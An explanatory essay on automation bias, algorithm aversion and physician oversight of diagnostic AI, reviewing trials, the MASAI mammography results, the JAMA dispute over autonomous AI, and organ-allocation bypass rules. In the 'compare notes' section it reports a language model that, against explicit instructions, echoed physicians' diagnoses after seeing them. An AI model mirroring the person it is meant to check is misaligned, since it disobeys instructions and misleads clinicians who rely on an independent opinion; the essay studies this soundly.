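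*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a crossover experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a torn knee ligament on MRI, both with and without AI. Of the errors they made with AI, 45.5% were attributable to automation bias. Because this is a share of errors rather than of scans, it can be high even when the AI is very useful. In a hypothetical group where AI cut errors from 100 to 44, and 20 of those 44 came from following the AI, the share would be 45.5% even though the AI had removed more than half of the errors.

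*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which half of them received unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

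Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7).

If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. That is a large effect, but half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, and the share in a hospital would hopefully be lower. If 5% were wrong, a 28-point drop on those cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points, and good advice on the other 95% could easily make up for it. The trial can't show whether it would, because no group worked without ChatGPT. The gap may also not be due entirely to deference, because even a physician who spotted every planted error would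 have lacked the help that the other group received on those cases.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that it shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A consultant or a textbook might mislead a physician just as easily. Nobody in the trial received the same errors from a person, so the result can't rule this out.

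Researchers could settle this by giving physicians identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, and telling one group that they came from ChatGPT and another that they came from an experienced colleague. If the wrong recommendations lowered scores equally in both groups, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If physicians followed ChatGPT's correct advice more than the colleague's as well, the label would be raising trust in general, not making errors harder to spot. A third group without advice would show how much of the gap between scores with correct and wrong advice comes from wrong advice doing harm, and how much from correct advice helping.

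Two experiments have compared AI and human labels on advice, with opposite results. In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists and other physicians received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice as lower in quality but still relied on it, and Romeo and Conti report that participants generally went along with advice from either source. This favours the reply, although the study used only eight cases on a website, and most of its participants were less experienced.

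Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that the labeled source of advice strongly affected whether people followed it. Before receiving any advice, participants in a trust game judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Of those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated themselves when they received no advice, and 44% did when an "AI" recommended it. The same advice from a "human expert" had no significant effect. But predicting a stranger's behavior is very different from diagnosis, and the physicians in *Do as AI say* are more like the people Qazi and colleagues tested than these participants are.

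A physician who follows an AI's wrong advice against the evidence in the patient's file fits the definition of automation bias, even if a colleague's wrong advice would have been just as persuasive. The comparison matters more for what a hospital should do about it. If a colleague's errors are just as persuasive, replacing the AI with a colleague helps only if the colleague makes fewer of them.

### Sixty patients and a wrong label

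Automation bias might fade as people see how a system's recommendations turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For every patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

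In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive |
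|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians lacked evidence partly because of their own treatment choices. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fared without the drug. Lack of evidence is a weaker excuse in the second experiment, where they left about 19 of the "lowly sensitive" patients untreated. About 13 of those would have recovered, but the physicians still rated the drug at 47.

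The AI explains only part of the mistake, since people tend to overrate a useless treatment when recoveries are common, even without a classification. The classification accounts for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. An earlier version of the experiment with anonymous internet users found the same pattern without explicitly presenting the classification as an AI's, which again suggests that some of the effect comes from the information itself rather than from its being attributed to an AI.

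Vinas and colleagues concede that following the label may have been a sensible policy. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no indication that the system was unvalidated, and were trained to follow established protocols. Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians' ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. That's hard to dispute for the useless drug. But the ratings of the working drug were almost perfect for the "lowly sensitive" patients and wrong only for the others.

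Neither explanation of the bias fits the experiments well. The physicians saw every outcome on the screen but may never have added them up, so their behavior falls somewhere between weak and strong bias. Those who considered the AI more reliable were no more swayed by its labels, which is some evidence against excess trust as the cause. However, in a dermatology experiment that Romeo and Conti review, trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in reliance.

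Evidence from real clinics is thinner and less alarming. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians didn't simply copy the chatbot. It is weaker evidence that physicians would catch a mistake, since the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the physicians would have written anyway.

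### What explanations, training and warnings do

Romeo and Conti found little support for the idea that adding explanations to an AI system's recommendations helps people spot bad reasoning. In one mammogram experiment, heatmaps showing where the AI had found something improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other studies in the review found that explanations strengthened unwarranted trust or that complicated ones added to the mental load. Very simple explanations did especially badly, and offering several formats did not significantly help people detect errors.

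Explaining a system's weaknesses can backfire by increasing people's trust in it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might err, even though they had been told that it made twice as many errors as participants did. Perhaps errors seem less worrying when people know their cause.

Some kinds of training help. People with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI advice about wounds, and non-experts who were given information about the subject relied less on wrong predictions. The effect of general knowledge about AI is less straightforward. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with minimal knowledge tended to avoid AI, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and people with extensive knowledge struck the best balance. A short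 course could in principle move staff from avoiding AI to relying on it too much. Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were still susceptible to automation bias after a 20-hour course, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Romeo and Conti also review a hiring experiment in which people checked more carefully after learning that the AI could make errors. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

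The 2026 follow-up to the Qazi trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings about specific cases. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time both groups received the errors, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

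The researchers present this as a way to preserve clinical judgment, and it may be one. But the traffic light also gave physicians new information about which recommendations were suspect, so they could have scored higher by deferring to the light instead of to ChatGPT, without judging the cases any more closely. Their performance when the light was green but the recommendation was wrong would help distinguish these two explanations. Such cases could be more common in practice than in a study with planted errors, because different language models may share the same mistakes.

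### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) documented the opposite tendency and called it algorithm aversion. People who had seen an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it had beaten a human forecaster in front of them. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Even the better forecaster is sometimes wrong, so people who drop a forecaster after its first visible error will often end up with a worse one.

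Logg and colleagues (2019) instead found algorithm appreciation, in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

These findings can be reconciled. People may prefer an algorithm to a stranger, prefer themselves to an algorithm, and turn against the algorithm once they have seen it fail. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who first saw a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. The same hospital staff could plausibly rely too much on a system in the months after a smooth launch and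 become averse to it after one embarrassing miss.

Too much trust in automation and too little have both caused harm in air defence. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts Patriot with the US Navy's AEGIS system, where a bias against the automation caused harm.

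Algorithm aversion in the strict sense requires the person to know that the system is more accurate. The judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions when they overrode the risk score, but they may have believed that they predicted better than it did. That would be overconfidence, which accurate performance figures might correct. Such figures would do less to change the minds of Dietvorst's participants, who had already seen the algorithm predict more accurately.

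People sometimes follow a system's advice selectively, which differs from both bias towards the system and aversion to it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied recommendations about which teachers' contracts to end. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch one, following the algorithm when it agreed with a stereotype. Romeo and Conti also list two other studies that found no automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs.

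### What a low override rate leaves open

An agency whose staff override only 3% of recommendations can't tell from that figure whether the staff are biased or judging well. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer overrides its wrong recommendations at rate *w* and its right ones at rate *r*, the override rate is *ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*. Very different values of *w* and *r* can produce the same override rate.

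Take three invented reviewers who each see 2,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and who each make 60 overrides:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60 | 0 | 98% |
| Reviewer B | 30 | 30 | 95% |
| Reviewer C | 3 | 57 | 92.3% |

All three reviewers override the system in 3% of cases. Reviewer A is excellent, Reviewer B leaves the system's accuracy unchanged, and Reviewer C does no better than someone picking cases at random. Reviewer C misses 97 of the system's mistakes and rejects 57 of its correct answers, so the same person can rely on a system both too much and too little.

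Even those 97 missed mistakes don't prove automation bias, because the files may have contained nothing to reveal them. To test for the bias, the agency could slip cases with known errors into the ordinary workload, make sure each file contains enough evidence to expose the error, and allow enough time to read it. It would also have to include cases where the system is right, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

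## Diagnosis: checking a system that outperforms the checker

Hospitals usually give a physician the last word on a diagnosis that an AI system suggests. The assumption is that a person and a computer together do better than either alone, which specialists in medical computing call the "fundamental theorem of informatics". According to BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), recent results contradict the theorem. Once the system diagnoses more accurately than the physician, the physician's review improves its accuracy only if the physician can identify enough of its errors.

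What a study can show about diagnostic AI depends on the cases it uses. In a written case, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and written up the findings. A study of past records uses real patients' charts, but nobody acts on the new diagnosis. Only a study with live patients can show whether anyone's health improved, and such studies are scarce. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies. Nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data.

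### Written cases

Much of the current argument stems from a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), who gave 50 physicians six written cases based on real patients. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are out of date, but it is still unclear why physicians who could consult a system that scored 92% scored only 76%. They had a chatbot that they could question as they liked, rather than a finished diagnosis to accept or reject, and about a third of them had never used generative AI. Some may never have obtained the answers that GPT-4 gave on its own, so the physicians' lower score doesn't necessarily mean that they overrode it.

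*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) followed up this explanation with the same six cases and scoring. Seventy US physicians pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions. It produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the physician's, listed where they disagreed and criticised each option. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own (AI as first opinion). The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers (AI as second opinion).

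The table shows the results alongside those of three other randomised studies listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. One is the 2024 trial. In another, by McDuff and colleagues (2025), 20 physicians worked on 302 published case puzzles. In the third, by Goh and colleagues (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases.

| Study | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
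|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff 2025, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh 2025, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett 2026, diagnosis | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

AI alone had the highest score in all four. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between AI alone and the physicians using it was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good, because AI alone was scored on only 30 sets of answers. (The abstract gives the score for AI alone as 90%, which seems to be the rounded median.)

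However, the physicians did much better with this version than without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that AI assistance has not improved open-ended diagnosis, but it bases this on the 2024 trial alone. Everett and colleagues credit their instructions for the improvement. They may be right, but only 8% of their physicians were new to generative AI, and nobody randomised physicians between the two trials. Some of the gain from a second opinion could also come from looking at the case twice.

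Written cases put a physician's review at a disadvantage, because the physician and the AI read the same text. The physician cannot see the patient wince or ask about a medicine missing from the notes, and so rarely has information, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, that the AI lacks. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases skip history-taking, examination and the choice of tests, and that language models may have an advantage because they trained on similar texts.

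A careful reader can still catch an error. In one case the AI stated that the patient had a fever. A physician objected that the case description didn't mention one, and the AI conceded that the measured temperature, 99.6°F, was not technically a fever.

### What happens when they compare notes

In the second-opinion group, Everett and colleagues compared the answers each physician gave before and after consulting the AI. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. About four in five score changes were therefore improvements, but in 8% of cases the physician would have scored higher by keeping the first answer.

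The AI also shifted towards the physicians. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the physicians' in 58 cases. When the AI had seen the physician's answers first, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, despite explicit instructions to disregard those answers, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen them.

A second opinion from a language model that has seen the first is worth less than it appears, because the model may be repeating the first opinion. A hospital that wants the AI to check the physician should probably not show it the physician's answer, for the same reason that a radiologist might read a scan before looking at the AI's flags.

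The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% CI 1.1 to 16) than those who saw it second. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues similarly found that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

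Neither result shows that early exposure improves judgment. If the AI is better than the physician, anything that makes the physician follow it more often will raise the average score and make the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, reports that in the 52 studies, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone, and some did worse. These results resemble those of the broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Still, in some teams the clinician added something to a good system.

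Some studies of complex cases support that more optimistic reading. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of written cases in which people and AI made systematically different errors, so each could compensate for the other. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* discusses a study by Lam and colleagues (2025), which found that physicians' input improved the answers of generative AI models. These results are a good reason to collect a physician's opinion but a weaker reason to let one physician overrule the AI, since a hospital could also combine the opinions by a fixed rule or send disagreements to a third person.

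### Real records from the emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues (2026, *Science*) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on real records. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model received notes from 76 cases at a major Boston emergency department, starting with the vital signs, basic history and first impression a nurse might record when a patient arrives. It gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%.

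That is 51 cases for the model, against 42 and 38 for the physicians. The model's lead over the better physician is nine cases, so its exact size is uncertain. The model also worked alone, from text without images, so the study provides no direct evidence about a physician reviewing its answers.

The model got 51 cases right and 25 wrong. If its errors and those of the better physician were independent, the physician would have been right in about 14 of the cases the model got wrong, and wrong in about 23 of those it got right. A physician who could tell these two groups apart would have been a very useful reviewer, but one who always insisted on their own answer would have lowered the score.

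Narang (2026) notes that emergency physicians at triage are often more concerned with where the patient should go and what to do immediately than with naming the disease. Rodman, whom Narang quotes, thinks the study shows that the model's diagnostic ability is more than a product of written cases, but doesn't show that deploying it would make a difference to patients.

Ferber and colleagues (2026) tested a system that had to gather more of the facts itself, in a simulated emergency department built from past records. On 311 cases, its diagnosis was right in 87.8%, against 78.1% for ten physicians, and it requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures while they requested 38.3%. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that models do well only because somebody else has gathered the facts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* points out that the simulated patients' answers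 came from discharge summaries, which hospitals write after they have worked out what was wrong. A real patient may leave out the important symptom or mention several irrelevant ones.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence from practice comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists look for small abnormalities in images of mostly healthy women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading.

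In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. This cut the reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening, either before the next screening or within two years of the woman's last one. The cancer detection and workload figures come from earlier analyses of the trial.

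| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the second row as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI support was less than 20% higher than without it. It narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers, but these comparisons are only descriptive.

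The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra cancers found at screening alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers would otherwise have turned up at the next screening, and a few might never have harmed anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

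Even so, MASAI removed the second radiologist's check on the first for most mammograms, and the results did not get worse. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and no group of women was screened by AI alone, so the trial could not measure what that remaining radiologist contributed.

The study that describes the reading rule compared two versions of an AI model on past mammograms. The older version has the same version number as the software in MASAI. It gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version did so for 93.5%. A programme that cleared every lower score without a radiologist would therefore have missed about 13% of those cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer. By this rough measure, the upgrade halved the share of cancers that would be missed if no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms.

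The comparison favours the radiologists, because it counts cancers that screening had already found. Both versions also gave a score of 10 to about 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. In MASAI, a high score only brought in a second reader, so AI might not have caught all of those cancers.

Results are similar when a physician works with a detector during colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial of 685 patients in which software pointed out growths to doctors in real time. The software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

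### Systems that already work without a reader

Some systems already make a diagnosis without a specialist checking it. The best-known checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the system's main trial included 900 people with diabetes. It found 87.2% of those with retinal damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist reread the images.

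Those figures aren't obviously better than a specialist's, and the FDA did not need them to be. For many patients, the realistic alternative may be no eye examination. A specialist can examine the people the system flags and catch false alarms, but the 12.8% of cases it misses get no human check.

Insulin dosing shows another way to limit a system, although it is treatment rather than diagnosis. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and the software can withhold advice or direct the patient to get help. The physician decides the range of acceptable doses but not each dose, which removes most opportunities for a bad override.

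Regulators have not yet decided how to treat more general systems. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the FDA considered, in an August discussion paper, assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians.

### The dispute in *JAMA*

The argument over physicians' review of AI intensified in August 2026, when *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They expect that by 2030 a physician supervising AI will worsen results on some tasks.

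The essay's general argument rests on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and the 52-study review. Its medical evidence, as Medical Economics describes it, includes these results:

- Google's AMIE, a conversational system, conducted 159 simulated consultations. Physicians who judged them rated its handling of patients' complaints favourably in 97% of cases, against 50% for physicians.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset.
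- A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a 2023 randomised trial, patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Of the items on this list, only the insulin trial involved live patients. The Microsoft comparison is hard to apply to a hospital, because a physician there with a difficult case would ask a colleague or look something up.

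Emanuel and his co-authors concede other limits besides the studies' reliance on simulations: language models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and medicine still involves physical procedures that robots can't perform. But they also point out that most of the studies did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If newer systems are better, the older studies understate what AI can do alone.

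They give two reasons why a physician might make a good system's output worse: algorithm aversion, which they consider strongest among highly trained experts, and deskilling, for which they cite the example of endoscopists who had worked with AI. Emanuel gave a third reason in an interview with Ron Southwick, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, a physician who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

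The arithmetic is correct, but the 99.9% is assumed, and none of the diagnostic studies above reports a figure close to it. In the Boston records, the model missed the diagnosis in a third of cases, so a competent reviewer would have plenty to correct.

Readers have reason to be wary of the Khoslas' part in this dispute, because Neal Khosla works at Curai Health and his father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Neal Khosla has written that he founded Curai to prove that AI could outperform people at the cognitive core of medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, an Italian article about the dispute, Curai treats patients online with AI but keeps a team of physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases. Vinay Prasad, a physician who thinks the central claim is entirely possible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend.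 That may be true, but it is little reason to discount the Khoslas' financial interest.

### Wachter, the AMA and the authors' answer

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, partly agrees with the essay. According to TecnoAndroid, he thinks that combining people and AI works, but that the person sometimes makes the result worse. He insists, however, that AI can't replace some of what physicians do, such as telling a patient about a bad prognosis or helping them choose what suits them. He calls the opposite assumption the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them.

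The comparison is a good argument for keeping physicians. It is a weaker argument for letting them make the final diagnosis, since a doorman can be worth his wages without operating the door. A physician could explain a diagnosis and discuss treatment without the power to change the system's findings. But talking with patients overlaps with diagnosing them when the conversation reveals a fact the system didn't have.

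The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objects that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some don't support the thesis. He also cites a February 2026 study in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with language models, and so didn't benefit from the models' knowledge. The AMA wants AI to work within a physician-supervised plan of care.

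Whyte's strongest point is the one about communication, because the written cases leave that step out. But it shows only that somebody may need to help the patient describe the problem. A nurse could do that, and a physician who did it wouldn't necessarily be good at overriding the diagnosis that followed. Whyte also asked Owens whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. It probably doesn't, but the essay's prediction is about particular tasks, including diagnosis.

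Emanuel answers the complaint about weak evidence by saying that ChatGPT appeared less than four years ago and that the prediction concerns the next four. He accepts that few studies took place in real clinics, and told Southwick that the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules holds such studies back. This is partly convincing, because a hospital would find it difficult today to let AI diagnose chest pain on its own, even in a trial. But the retinopathy and insulin trials went ahead, so at least narrow tasks can be tested. In September, Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated the prediction in an opinion piece, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

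In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raises a different objection, based on research on the quality of care. Hospitals have often improved something they could measure, such as how well staff follow a guideline, without making patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the trial's main outcome. If a better diagnosis doesn't change the patient's outcome, a physician who makes the diagnosis slightly worse may not change it either. Ranji's objection therefore weakens both the case for autonomous AI and the case against physicians overriding it.

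### The trial that would settle it

Both sides want more evidence from real clinics. The decisive trial would randomly assign live patients to AI alone, a physician alone or a physician who reviews the AI's diagnosis, and would then follow their health. The trials with live patients described above each leave something out:

| Trial | Clinician alone | Both | AI alone | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
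| MASAI | Yes | Yes | No | Interval cancers |
| Colonoscopy | Yes | Yes | No | Adenomas found |
| Kenyan clinics | Yes | Yes | No | Treatment failure |
| Insulin dosing | Yes | No | Yes | Time to the right dose |
| Retinopathy | No | No | Yes | Accuracy of diagnosis |

The system in the AI-alone group would have to question the patients itself. If a nurse or physician prepared a summary, the trial would repeat the main weakness of the written cases. The trial should measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as treatment failure, an avoidable hospital admission or death.

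Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose treatment fails in 5% of patients in one group and 4% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 6,700 patients in each group, or about 20,000 in all. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead, which is understandable given the cost.

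The combined group needs more thought than the other two, because "a physician reviews the diagnosis" can mean many things. Physicians who can overrule the AI whenever they disagree might make results worse, while those who can do so only when they have a new fact, such as a symptom the patient didn't tell the AI about, might improve them. The researchers could test these as separate groups. They could also run the AI for patients who see only a physician, without showing the physician its answer, and record every disagreement and what happened to the patient afterwards. That would show how often the physician was right when the two disagreed.

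A hospital could ethically begin the trial with a task where mistakes are reversible and patients with a missed diagnosis soon return, but not with chest pain. It could stop the trial if one group did clearly worse.

Even a clear result would apply only to one task and one version of the system. MASAI enrolled its first patients in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. By then, a newer version of one AI model for reading mammograms missed half as many radiologist-detected cancers as an earlier version. A hospital that showed in 2026 that its physicians improved on the AI would have to check again after the next upgrade.

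## Allocation: ranked lists, risk scores and the people who depart from them

Overriding a ranked list affects everyone on it. If a surgeon gives a donated kidney to the patient ranked fortieth, the 39 people ahead may object even if the transplant succeeds.

Staff may have reason to follow an allocation system because it applies a rule that a body with public authority set in advance, or because it predicts something, such as whether a child is in danger, better than they do. A rule set in advance can be unwise, but it can't be inaccurate in the way a bleed detector can, because it doesn't predict anything. Anyone who departs from it has to explain what authority they have to use their own ranking instead. When a caseworker departs from a risk score, the main question is whether the caseworker is right often enough.

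### How the match run works

The US system for allocating organs applies a rule of this public kind. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national policy, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Regional organ procurement organisations (OPOs) recover organs from deceased donors and offer them to transplant centres. About 90,000 people wait for a kidney each year, according to Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. A kidney normally reaches one of them like this:

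1. Software takes the donor's details and leaves out candidates who couldn't use the kidney, for example because of their blood type.
2. It numbers the remaining candidates in the order that national policy prescribes. Waiting time counts most, but children, people whose antibodies rule out most donors, and people nearby also get priority.
3. The OPO offers the kidney to the first candidate through that person's transplant centre, which accepts or declines on the candidate's behalf.
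4. If the centre declines, it records a refusal code, and the OPO moves on to the next candidate.

The numbered list is called the match run. It comes from a fixed rule, not from a model that learned from past allocations.

The rule does contain one prediction, the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which estimates from facts about the donor how long a kidney is likely to last. The index sorts kidneys into four classes with different priorities. In October 2024, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the formula. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that the share of best-class kidneys that came from Black donors then rose from 7% to 17%. Surgeons who thought the old formula underrated those kidneys could accept more of them, but only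 the OPTN could change the ranking for everyone.

### Allocation out of sequence

Suppose an OPO has offered a kidney to 28 candidates and their centres have all declined. Instead of trying the 29th, it calls a centre it expects to accept, and that centre gives the kidney to whichever of its patients it prefers. The centres it skipped may never learn that the kidney existed. This is allocation out of sequence, which HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines as a departure from the match run inconsistent with OPTN policy.

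When OPOs skip a candidate, they record a bypass code instead of a refusal. Code 861 stands for an operational reason at the OPO and 862 for the donor's medical urgency. Codes 863 and 887 mark an attempt to place the organ quickly, and 799 means "other", with a box for an explanation. Yu and colleagues use these codes to classify each transplant. If a donor's two kidneys go to the candidates ranked 30th and 150th, and the first bypass code appears at the 100th, only the first kidney was allocated in sequence.

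The codes are an imperfect record. In a letter to the OPTN that December, HRSA (2025) described "open offers", in which a centre accepts a kidney for one patient and then gives it to another. The OPO typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no", and only the latest answer remains in the final data. Anyone checking that match run later would conclude that the first patient had turned the kidney down.

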